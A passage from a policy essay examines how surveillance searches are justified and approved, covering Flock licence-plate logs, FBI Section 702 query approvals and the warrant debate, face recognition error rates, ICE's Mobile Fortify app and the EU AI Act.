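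EFF accepts that some of these searches may well have concerned real crimes. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, logged 22 searches after a tip about someone "causing harm during protests", which suggests the officer was trying to protect the demonstrators. In most cases, though, the officer named no offence, so a reader of the log can't tell whether the police were looking for a vandal or for everyone who attended.

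Flock replied in *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) that the searches were a small fraction of activity on its network, involving 19 agencies, or about 0.48 per cent of the total. It also argued that protest-related wording does not by itself show that police were targeting peaceful protest. The second point is fair, but the count is too low, because 19 is the number of agencies that EFF linked to the "No Kings" protests of June and October 2025 alone. EFF's full total of more than 50 comes to about 1.3 per cent. That is still small, but it includes only agencies whose officers entered a reason recognisably related to protests. Officers gave vague reasons such as "investigation" or "suspect" for about a fifth of all the searches, and it is unknown how many of those concerned protests.

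Another set of searches was similarly ambiguous. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had entered "roma" or a slur for Romani people as part of the reason for hundreds of searches, often without mentioning any crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, used the slur while running a tool that finds vehicles travelling together. EFF calls these searches racist by definition, but some of the departments gave other explanations. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said that more than two dozen entries all belonged to one inquiry into suspected contracting fraud, and admitted that the wording was inappropriate. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, defended more than 150 entries, saying that detectives have to use the exact terms already attached to a case. Flock attributed the problem to training and supervision in individual departments. Recording the offence and the facts that led to the vehicle would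 have settled most of these disputes.

Officers also gave clear reasons that had little to do with crime. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, EFF reported in 2026, and 26 agencies searched over noise complaints. The officers could state these reasons truthfully because no rule disallowed them.

### From free text to a menu, and then to a case number

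Flock has since redesigned its reason field, in one respect moving in the opposite direction to the FBI. In June 2025 it introduced a tool to block searches made for forbidden purposes, such as abortion inquiries in states that protect that data. Officers could get past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to the ACLU (2026). In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to pick an offence from a list of standard crime categories. The company's *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) explained that the written reason would become optional unless the officer chose "Other" or the agency required it.

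A menu of reasons makes searches easy to count by category, and it lets a city allow outside police to search its cameras for stolen cars while refusing immigration searches. Both uses depend on officers choosing truthfully, and the ACLU objects that the menu gives them a list of acceptable answers. An officer who might once have typed "protest" can now select an offence that no reviewer would question, so the log may be less informative even though it looks tidier.

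The latest change is more promising. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), announced that every police search would need a case code by the end of the year. The code had been optional since July 2025. Rankin and Lauer report that it will come from the department's own records system. Officers can skip it in an emergency, and the software will then flag the search for review. The ACLU doubts that the code, which did little when it was optional, will do more once it is required.

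A case code has one advantage over a word, which is that it points to a file other people have written in, so a reviewer can check whether the car is connected to the case. If nobody checks, an officer can enter the code of a real but unrelated case and the search will go through.

### How false and empty reasons come to light

A single search logged with the reason "investigation" looks like ordinary police work, but a hundred such searches for the same car by one officer can suggest misuse. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a police officer with misconduct in early 2026, after investigators found that he had searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times. He had also searched for her former partner's plate 55 times in two months. He gave "investigation" as the reason every time, according to Kilmer (2026) in *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner*. One of the two people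 exposed him by looking up their own plate on a website that publishes Flock logs.

A specific false reason can be more convincing than a vague one. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had been to an abortion clinic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he admitted labelling his searches as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office. Police do carry out welfare checks, so the label alone would not raise suspicion. To test it, a reviewer would have to find out whether anyone had asked for a check on the girlfriend.

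Scanning the logs for suspicious words mainly catches people who gave their real reason for searching. A newspaper in Tiburon, California, audited six months of searches of the town's license plate records and found 16,029 that were potentially illegal. The keywords the police department had used in its own audit would have missed nearly 97 per cent of them, Local News Matters reported.

Political misuse is probably harder to spot than stalking. A jealous officer searches repeatedly, often at night. An officer who wants to know which councillor's car was outside a union meeting needs to search only once, during working hours, and can enter the number of a real but unrelated case.

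Even a detailed and accurate reason may not show why someone ran a search. In Johnson County, Texas, a sheriff's official searched for a woman's car with the note "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said his office feared for her safety and was treating her as a missing person, and Flock Safety has relied on that account. EFF later obtained records showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and consulted prosecutors about possible charges. The note is consistent with both accounts, and the case file was needed to show that deputies were also conducting a death investigation.

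A search may have both a lawful purpose and a political one. In 2025 a driver raised his middle finger at Border Patrol vehicles carrying detainees, then allegedly pulled in front of one and forced it to brake hard. An officer ran seven searches for his plate, citing the federal law against assaulting officers, and prosecutors later charged the driver under federal law. The stated reason was specific and named a real offence, but it doesn't show whether the officer would have made the same effort over a driver who had cut in without the gesture.

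The FBI's query standard has the same limit. An analyst with ten equally good leads on foreign influence could follow up only the five that involve one party and write a truthful, sufficient reason for each search. Every search would pass review, and only someone who also knew about the other five leads could see the bias.

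## Requiring a second person's approval

Someone who records a reason for a search may still be the only person who judges whether that reason is good enough. An approval rule requires a second person to agree before the search runs. A jealous officer then has to deceive a colleague as well as enter a reason, and if an analyst has misread the rules, the second person may catch the mistake.

Approvers differ in what they know and whom they answer to. A supervisor knows the case and can answer quickly, but may share the searcher's assumptions. An agency lawyer has less stake in the investigation and should know the rules better. The agency's deputy head can ask whether a lawful search is also wise, but has time to review relatively few requests. A judge doesn't work for the agency, but is likely to take longest and sees only what the agency puts in its application.

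Most licence-plate searches involve none of these people. The Flock logs that EFF obtained average about ten searches a day per agency. A sergeant in an average department could check ten a day, but large departments run far more, and police chasing a car that has just left a robbery can't wait for approval. An agency that wants approvals therefore has to choose which searches need them. Where rules require two people to check a face match, the second person decides whether the software found the right face, not whether the search was proper.

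### The FBI's ladder

The FBI matches the seniority of the approver to the sensitivity of the search. The rules below apply to messages collected under Section 702.

| Subject of the search | Who must approve | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner | Nobody | |
| Any American | An FBI lawyer | April 2024 |
| Many people at once, in a batch job | An FBI lawyer | June 2021 for 100 or more searches, September 2023 for all |
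| A US religious organisation or someone prominent in one | An FBI lawyer | March 2022 |
| A US elected official, political appointee, candidate, political organisation or someone prominent in one, news organisation or journalist | A senior FBI lawyer and the Deputy Director | March 2022 |

RISAA introduced the approval rule for all searches about Americans. On 20 April 2024, the day the act became law, Paul Abbate, then the Deputy Director, emailed the whole workforce that the rule applied immediately. Field office staff now send a form to the office's chief lawyer or deputy chief lawyer, and headquarters staff send it to a national security lawyer. When they run the search, the software prompts them for the approver's name and the date. An approval lasts at most 180 days. Staff can search without approval if they reasonably believe the search could help prevent death or serious injury.

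Under RISAA, a supervisor can approve an ordinary search about an American, but the FBI requires a lawyer's approval. The FBI considered relaxing this requirement but decided in 2025 to keep it for the time being. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General advised it to assess the risks first if it returned to the idea, and to consider a trial. The separate rule for religious organisations currently adds little because every search about an American already goes to a lawyer, but it would matter if supervisors began to approve ordinary searches.

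The requirement for the Deputy Director's approval protects people in public life, and RISAA bars political appointees from the approval process for these searches and for batch searches. But the requirement doesn't cover most of the people caught up in the FBI's worst known searches, such as arrested protesters and campaign donors, who usually aren't politicians, journalists or prominent members of a campaign. A batch search for either group would now need a lawyer's approval, but would reach the Deputy Director only if someone decided that it belonged there. FBI policy also tells staff to consult a lawyer on any other "sensitive" matter that headquarters ought to know about, but the person who wants to search decides which matters qualify.

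For one kind of search, the subject must give the approval. The FBI now needs a member of Congress's consent before looking them up solely to add detail to a warning that foreign spies are targeting them, unless the Deputy Director finds that the matter is too urgent to wait.

### Batch jobs

Approval has its best record with the FBI's batch jobs, which run many searches at once. Justice Department reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch job. The reviewers still check all of these jobs, and since that change they have found two searches that failed the query standard.

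That comparison makes the approval rule look more effective than it is, because staff have almost stopped running batch jobs. The FBI approved 214 of them in the eighteen months from March 2022 and 29 in the twenty-one months from September 2023. The earlier figure may leave out jobs of fewer than 100 searches, which didn't yet need approval, so the real fall may be steeper. FBI witnesses attributed some of the decline to the approval rule. Another likely cause is that the FBI took Section 702 data out of DIVS, the tool that had the batch function, in the same month that it extended the rule.

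Better evidence comes from the period before that change. Large batch jobs had needed approval since 2021, and the FBI approved 44 jobs between March and August 2023. In their reviews that year, the department's lawyers found no large batch job that failed the standard. A lawyer who receives a list of 300 names with a single justification is well placed to ask what connects each name to a foreign power, a question searchers often skipped in 2020 and 2021.

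### Searches for any American

In the year after RISAA, 68 searches for Americans failed the query standard, most because of mistakes in typing or setting limits. The approver had usually agreed to a sound search, and the user then ran a slightly different one. Only 18 lacked sufficient facts from the start, so by the reviewers' assessment the approving lawyers let through about one bad search in every 500.

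The failure rate depends on government lawyers agreeing with one another. Reviewers work outside the FBI and can question the person who ran the search, but they start from much the same paperwork as the approver. If an analyst gives a false account of an informant's report and the FBI lawyer believes it, the reviewer may believe it too. A low failure rate shows that searchers and approvers now understand the rule, which they clearly did not in 2020, but it is weaker evidence that deliberate misuse is rare.

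Another 49 searches met the standard but had no lawyer's approval. Nearly half of them happened in the first two months, while staff were getting used to the rule. They were possible because the approval form is separate from the search software, which relies on the user to type in a lawyer's name and a date. Witnesses suggested building the form into the software, but the system is too old to take the change. A dishonest user could therefore enter a lawyer's name without getting approval, and the FBI would have to discover this afterwards by looking for the form.

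A search for an American can avoid the approval step if it is wrongly labelled as foreign. Reviewers found 66 such searches in the year after RISAA, and nobody had approved 59 of them. Two of the searches concerned people or organisations in the sensitive categories. The message filter that let staff read one person's correspondence without giving a reason didn't require approval either.

Staff who spoke to the inspector general generally said that lawyers responded promptly. Some wanted national security lawyers at headquarters to take over from field office lawyers, who have less expertise and, in some offices, a heavy workload. Headquarters doesn't have enough lawyers for this. The mid-sized office that requires a reason for every search also sends every search to a lawyer, and its lawyers have not found the work unreasonable. Agents and analysts there said they valued the "top cover"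 this gave them.

Someone who has a lawyer's approval for a search may feel less responsible for it, while the lawyer may rely on the searcher's account of the facts. The FBI partly addressed this risk in July 2024, when it made approvers subject to consequences for improper searches as well.

### Politicians, parties and the press

The FBI Deputy Director's approval role dates from March 2022. Reviewers had found several improper searches on sensitive subjects, including one for a member of Congress and others for government employees, and the Justice Department's leadership told the FBI to add a check. The new rule did not prevent improper searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge later that year. Reviewers found that staff ran a number of sensitive searches without approval in 2022 and 2023, most often because they misunderstood which searches the rule covered.

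The record since RISAA is better. Staff marked 1,075 searches as sensitive in the law's first year, and reviewers found none that failed the query standard. The total includes an unstated number from the catch-all category of other sensitive matters, so not all of the searches concerned politicians or journalists.

Reviewers found nine sensitive searches that lacked a required approval. For two, a lawyer's approval had expired after 180 days. The other seven concerned the news media, and one user ran them all. The user wrote on the form that the searches needed the Deputy Director's approval and sent it to an FBI lawyer, who approved them without pointing out that the Deputy Director's approval was still missing. The user then ran the searches without marking them as sensitive, so the software never prompted for that approval. The software could have caught the error if it had checked the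 form.

Abbate told the inspector general that he studied each request in detail and asked whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Other witnesses confirmed that he often demanded briefings or sent requests back to be narrowed. He refused several, either because a less intrusive way existed or because of "optics". Another witness remembered two or three refusals. Dan Bongino, who took over in March 2025, declined to be interviewed, but one witness said he seemed at first to work similarly.

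Nobody can check these recollections against a record. The FBI files the requests that its Deputy Director approves and keeps no count of the rest, so it could not tell the inspector general how many he had refused or what they were about. If every approved search in a year passed review, the Deputy Director may have been strict, or staff may have sent him only strong cases and he signed them all. Intelligence agencies publish how many requests to unmask an American's name they refuse, so publishing a comparable figure for sensitive searches would not be unusual.

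If someone repeatedly asks to search for the same candidate and the Deputy Director keeps refusing, those requests may also be the only evidence of a political motive, yet the FBI currently doesn't have to keep them. The inspector general recommended recording every request and its outcome. The FBI replied that this would need a "new nonstandard method" and more resources without further protecting Americans' privacy. The inspector general disagreed and said a spreadsheet in the Deputy Director's office would do. The inspector general has the better argument, since there appear to be few requests and a spreadsheet costs very little.

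Careful approval takes time. Several witnesses said some requests had waited weeks or months, though some of them thought this was right for such sensitive searches. The wait matters most when the search is meant to help its subject, such as a candidate whom a foreign service is trying to deceive, because the warning may come too late to be useful.

### Whether a judge should decide

Everyone who approves the FBI's searches of Section 702 data works for the FBI. Civil liberties groups and many members of Congress from both parties want the government to get a warrant or another court order before it searches the data for an American's messages.

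Part of their case is constitutional. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains that most lawyers accept that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the foreigners abroad whom the programme targets. The dispute is over whether looking for an American in the collected messages is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, which would need a warrant or a recognised exception. A federal appeals court opinion gave some support to the view that it is a separate search in 2019, and a district judge in New York supported that view in the same case in December 2024. The FISA Court has rejected it.

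The practical case for a judge's approval over an agency lawyer's is that a judge is more independent. An agency's lawyers can make the same mistakes as its leaders, or be afraid to refuse them. In 2021 the FISA Court criticised a lenient reading of the query standard, and an FBI lawyer who shared that reading would have approved searches that broke the rule. A federal judge has less to fear from the director or the president.

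Requiring a warrant would also change what the government must show. Two bills introduced in 2026, the SAFE Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would require the government to get either a criminal wiretap warrant or an ordinary FISA order, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which opposes the bills. For an ordinary FISA order, the government must show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent, according to the national security publication Lawfare. A campaign donor would almost never meet that test, and most protesters would not either.

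Opponents say that a warrant rule would be too slow, that judges could not handle the number of searches, and that the FBI would miss threats. The centre argues that such a rule would make intelligence collection harder, "if not impossible". That overstates the effect, since the government could still collect everything it collects now and search it freely for foreigners. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. That figure supports having the programme, but it gives little indication of how much of the material came from searching for Americans.

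The objection that there are too many searches for courts to review has weakened. No court could have examined all the searches for Americans that the FBI ran in 2021. The 2025 total comes to about thirty per working day, and several may concern the same person and could go into one application. That is still a lot of work for judges, but the case for keeping review inside the FBI was much stronger before the FBI's own lawyers began reading every request.

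A warrant law could exempt emergencies, where speed matters, just as RISAA already lets searches that might save a life go ahead without a lawyer's approval. For searches about politicians and journalists, a judge might be no slower than the Deputy Director, who can take months to approve one.

The worry about missed threats is harder to answer, because of the probable cause test. The query standard lets the FBI search for the shipyard engineer whom a foreign intelligence officer has been emailing. Under the ordinary FISA test, a judge would have to refuse that search because nothing suggests that the engineer is a foreign agent, and a criminal warrant would require evidence of a crime. The FBI would lose the search while it is still trying to find out whether the engineer is a recruit, a target or simply a colleague at another yard.

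Searches meant to protect a victim raise the same problem. The FBI could ask the victim for consent, as it must with members of Congress, but only once it knew who the victim was and was willing to reveal its interest. Even some searches about the target or subject of an FBI investigation would lack probable cause, since being under investigation doesn't establish it.

Congress could separate the two halves of the warrant proposal by having a judge apply the FBI's present query standard instead of probable cause. This would take the decision away from the agency and still allow the search for the engineer. It would also allow more searches than a warrant requirement would, so it would not satisfy those who think that reading an American's messages always requires probable cause. But in most past improper searches, staff failed to meet the existing standard, and that standard would protect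 the 19,000 donors if somebody independent applied it.

A requirement to get a judge's approval can fail because staff don't recognise that a search needs an order, or choose not to request one. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get an order from the FISA Court before opening the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several searches that needed one.

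Judges also depend on what the agency tells them. While investigating possible links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia, the FBI asked the FISA Court for orders to monitor a former campaign adviser. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found serious problems with the accuracy and completeness of the four applications. The court had approved the surveillance on a misleading account, despite the probable cause requirement and the judges' independence.

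CyberScoop (2026) found that supporters and critics of Section 702 disagreed about what the figures since the 2024 reforms showed. That isn't surprising, because the figures measure how well staff follow the current rules. They can support a claim that the FBI's lawyers apply the query standard properly, but they can't show whether the standard protects Americans enough, or whether those lawyers would resist a director who wanted a search done.

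### The vote, the lapse and the fight over renewal

In April 2024, an amendment to RISAA that would have required a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. RISAA passed without it and renewed Section 702 for only two years. According to Lawfare, the programme's supporters accepted the short extension to keep the warrant requirement out.

The argument resumed before the two years were up, and some positions had shifted. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, had voted for the amendment. In December 2025 he still said it was important to get a warrant requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025). By April 2026 he said that the 2024 reforms had made a huge difference and that 2026 was "a whole different context", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).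 President Trump wanted an extension without changes.

Congress first put off the April deadline by ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal. ABC News (2026) reported that the bill would have raised criminal penalties for abuse and required written statements from the FBI for searches involving Americans. The bill did not require a warrant, The Washington Times (2026) noted, and the Senate declined to take it up. Both chambers instead passed a 45-day extension. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has long advocated a warrant requirement, supported the extension in return for a commitment to press for declassifying a FISA Court opinion dated 17 March (Nextgov/FCW, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026).

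The next attempt failed for reasons that had little to do with search approvals. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte was in line for the job, and Trump said he would oppose one unless Congress tied it to election legislation, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), published by the trade association ASA.

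The bill still lost some votes over the warrant question. On 11 June the House rejected another extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it. DeCamp (2026) reported in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* that one of them, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, said Republicans who wanted the bill to pass should add a warrant requirement for US citizens. Writing for EFF the day before the vote, Guariglia (2026) argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress should let the law expire if it would not add one.

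Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress created it in 2008. The repeal was automatic and also removed the rest of Title VII of the surveillance act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). But the certification that allows collection to continue runs until 17 March 2027, and phone and internet companies must keep handing over messages until then. The FBI's approval rules should also last until that date, because they are part of the querying procedures that the court reviews with each certification.

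Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress takes office in January. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore and extend the law. They warned that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad, although collection doesn't have to stop before March.

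Supporters of the programme want to renew it before the new members arrive. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also want renewal this year. Wyden opposes renewing the law before January without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them.

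More than 25 groups, including EFF, wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose using the defence bill. They asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order before the government searches Americans' private communications, and to stop the government from buying personal data from commercial brokers. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that the warrant requirement would not protect foreigners abroad.

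In early December negotiators from the two chambers had still not published a final defence bill, and it was unclear whether the bill would revive Section 702 or say anything about warrants. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, doesn't want to wait. If renewal slips to the first quarter of 2027, he said in an interview quoted in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), "it's going to be a very different 702".

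## Controls for face recognition and AI search

The approval rules for Section 702 searches depend on what the searcher declares beforehand, such as whether the subject is an American or a politician. A searcher can easily make these declarations about a name or an email address, but can't honestly make them about a photograph of a stranger, because the purpose of the search is to find out who the stranger is.

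### Searches that contain no name

A city might require its police chief to approve any search for a candidate for office. With face recognition, nobody may know that a search falls under this rule until the result appears. For example, an officer could crop a face from a photograph of the crowd at a march and submit it, and the software could return the name of a woman running for the school board. Software that enforces the rule by checking typed names against a list of candidates would miss this search because the officer never typed a name.

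Plain-language search has the same gap. A request for "people carrying green placards near the town hall on Saturday" picks out a political group without naming anyone. The software applies the request to every camera the officer can access, so it can set off hundreds of searches that a log of requests will count as one.

An officer could ask an *AI agent*, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, who had organised a march. With enough access, the agent could pull the footage, run every clear face against a gallery, look up the plates of cars parked nearby and search for the contacts of anyone it had identified, all under the single reason the officer gave. The FBI's batch jobs went wrong in a similar way, but the analyst who searched for 19,000 campaign donors had the list beforehand, so a lawyer could have read it. An agent takes its later search terms from its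 earlier results, so neither the officer nor an approver can know at the start whom it will look up.

Unlike an ordinary search, which ends when it returns its results, a standing alert keeps checking everything that passes the cameras for a face or licence plate an officer has entered, until someone switches it off. For example, a supervisor might approve an alert on a robbery suspect in March. If police clear him in April and nobody cancels the alert, it will still be reporting his movements in October, when he is speaking at rallies.

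### What a search of ten million faces returns

Face recognition software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match when the score passes a *threshold*. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that pass the threshold by mistake. One in a million sounds negligible, but a search compares the photograph with every face in the gallery. With 10 million faces, the expected number of wrong matches in each search is

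10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

A search that returns ten wrong names on average has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of returning none. The wrong names appear whether or not the gallery contains the right person. If it does, that person is one of about eleven candidates.

If police search the same gallery for 500 marchers, using a clear photograph of each, the number of wrong names depends on how strict the threshold is.

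| False match rate per comparison | Wrong names per search | Wrong names from 500 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that 400 of the marchers are in the gallery. At the loosest setting, the software might find 360 of them, so about one name in fifteen on the list would be right. A stricter threshold misses more people, because some pairs of photographs of the same person also score below it. If the software still found 340 marchers at a false match rate of one in 100 million, the list would have about 390 names, and seven in eight would be right.

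Even at the loosest setting, someone with other data, such as home addresses, can get a usable list. The wrong names come from all over the gallery, but most marchers probably live nearby. If the city's residents make up 2 per cent of the gallery, discarding everyone who lives elsewhere would cut the 5,000 wrong names to about 100 and keep most of the right ones.

Errors are more likely with bad photographs and between relatives, who look alike, but this arithmetic assumes that errors are spread evenly. In November 2025 a coalition of civil liberties groups asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, to stop using Mobile Fortify. The groups said that face recognition is less accurate with the kind of pictures agents take in the field, and that misidentifications are virtually certain because agents mainly scan people of colour, according to Biometric Update's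 *Civil liberties groups demand DHS shut down ICE’s Mobile Fortify app*.

The groups also said that the scanning would be "just as disturbing even if the technology was 100 percent accurate". Where the motive is political, better accuracy makes things worse because it helps the official identify the people who marched. Raising the match threshold protects people who never went to the march from wrong matches, but it also makes the official's list more accurate.

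A smaller gallery protects both people who might be wrongly matched and marchers who might be identified. If the gallery holds only 10,000 people wanted for crimes, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison gives 0.01 wrong names per search, or about five for all 500 marchers. Almost every marcher whom the police don't already want stays anonymous, however accurate the software is.

### Face recognition in US immigration enforcement

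ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, draws on databases holding 1.2 billion images. If it compared a photograph with all of them at a false match rate of one in a million, each search would produce about 1,200 wrong matches. So it presumably searches only some of the images, uses a much stricter threshold, or shows agents only the top results.

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app in June 2025, drawing on leaked emails. The app relies on a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) system that normally photographs travellers as they enter or leave the country. Agents on the street now search a gallery that includes people who were photographed to get through an airport. Under the German rule of purpose limitation, this new use would need its own justification.

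ICE also puts few limits on whose face an agent may submit. EPIC (2025), which led the coalition, cited reporting that agents use the app on anyone they meet and want to identify. DHS's privacy analysis indicates that people cannot opt out and that the department keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens, so a scan of a bystander at a demonstration would stay on file through at least three presidential elections.

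The human check has failed at least sometimes. The coalition cited the case of a US citizen whom ICE reportedly judged deportable based on a "biometric confirmation of his identity". 404 Media has also reported that the app misidentified one woman twice.

In early 2026 DHS sent thousands of ICE and CBP agents to Minnesota in Operation Metro Surge, which led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the face recognition app Mobile Fortify as integral to the campaign. The ACLU of Wisconsin reports that agents in Minneapolis and Chicago used the technology on legal observers and peaceful protesters as well as immigrants.

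Three people who had watched immigration agents at work sued DHS on 24 July 2026. They say the department illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed vetted passengers through border checks (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). They argue that DHS broke federal privacy law by secretly collecting data on people who document ICE operations (Wilkins, *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*, 2026). LawHelpNY, a legal information site, mentions similar reports of people losing TSA PreCheck, the faster lane at airport security, after agents scanned them.

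These are allegations, but information collected on the street could plausibly affect a person's treatment at the airport. Maine court records show that ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). The penalty is also hard to challenge because DHS can cancel a travel privilege without charging anyone, so no criminal court examines the search behind the cancellation.

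Face recognition is spreading to other police agencies. In September 2025 ICE signed a contract with Clearview AI, a company that built its gallery by copying photographs from websites and social media. In November 2025 CBP released a face recognition app for state and local police. By February 2026 the app was no longer in Google's app store, and it was unclear whether any department was using it, according to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026). But *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE plans to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand agencies.

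ICE is also linking the records that a biometric match can lead to. It is building a common data and AI layer that connects its investigation and deportation branches with other agencies' data, and it already uses 12 AI applications, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). The German constitutional court's objection to merged police data in Hesse also applies to this system.

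Chicago and Illinois have sued DHS over Mobile Fortify, and an ACLU lawyer told Democracy Now! in January 2026 that the street scans were "blatantly illegal". Controls aimed at rogue agents would do little to stop the scans, since agents seem to have used the app as ICE intended. The coalition asked DHS to end the practice, and some members of Congress have asked ICE to do the same.

### The EU AI Act

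The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, sets stricter rules for identifying people by their faces in live footage than in recorded images.

Article 5 of the Act, which Prighter reproduces, bans police from identifying people in live footage of public places, with three exceptions. They may do so to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing it, and police may only confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance and limit its duration, area and the people it covers. In an emergency, police may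 start first and apply within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete everything.

Under these rules, police couldn't scan a march to learn who was there, but they might lawfully scan it for one murder suspect. The cameras would still process every marcher's face.

Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act covers face recognition on recorded images, such as photographs of a march. To search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, police must get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If authorisation is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a real threat of a crime or a missing person. They must record each use in the police file and report to regulators once a year.

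The rule for recorded images has gaps that matter for political misuse:

- Police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. An officer who says that the man in the picture threw a bottle can get his name without asking anyone.
- Authorisation can come two days after the search. Deleting the data doesn't remove the name from the officer's memory.
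- Live searches need a court or an *independent* administrative authority. For recorded images the word "independent" is missing, so a body closer to the police or the government could probably decide, although its decisions must be open to review by a court.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The waiver is therefore available to the agencies most likely to search for protesters. Article 12 requires the software to log each use, including the database it searched and the people who checked the result, according to the Commission's *Article 12* page.

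An app like Mobile Fortify might fall partly outside these rules. The Act's preamble says that police and immigration officers should still be able, without prior authorisation, to identify someone who is present at an identity check and refuses or is unable to give a name. An officer who stops a protester and photographs his face could rely on that passage, though it would be much harder to use it to justify photographing a crowd from across the square.

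Article 5 also bans software that builds face galleries by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, which rules out Clearview's method. It bans systems that sort people by their faces or other biometric data to infer their political opinions, with an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement.

European police have already used face recognition to identify protesters. In 2019 Moscow police found pictures online of a man riding the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and used face recognition to identify him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023, in *Glukhin v. Russia*, that this use of face recognition had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was only a petty offence, so it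 is doubtful whether such a search would have the link to a crime that Article 26(10) requires.

The EU AI Act's bans on live identification and scraped galleries have applied since 2 February 2025. Its rules on authorisation for recorded images, the two-person check and logs were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the reason was delays in technical standards and in setting up national regulators.

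Many police forces could have longer to comply. If a system was on the market before the new date and its design doesn't change significantly, public authorities have until 2 August 2030. The extension applies to a product's type and model, so a force could buy another copy of an older product in 2028 and still qualify. Until these rules apply, data protection law and national law mainly govern how a police force compares recorded faces with a gallery.

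There is still little practice under the Act. An early decision on authorising biometric identification considered the location and the effect on people's rights as well as whether the technology worked, according to *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* on the law firm blog Dostupný advokát.

### Intelligence agencies and the national security exemption

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. The exemption can therefore cover private contractors as well as spy agencies.

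The AI Act's national security exemption may be narrower than it looks. In 2020 the EU's top court ruled that the national security exception to EU law covers only what governments do without involving private companies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the Act's wording conflicts with that ruling, and that a future case could bring the Act back into line. The exemption also covers only systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as national security, so if a police force uses the same system to investigate crime, the Act applies to that use. Data protection law may also apply, for example when an agency analyses records that a phone company collected.

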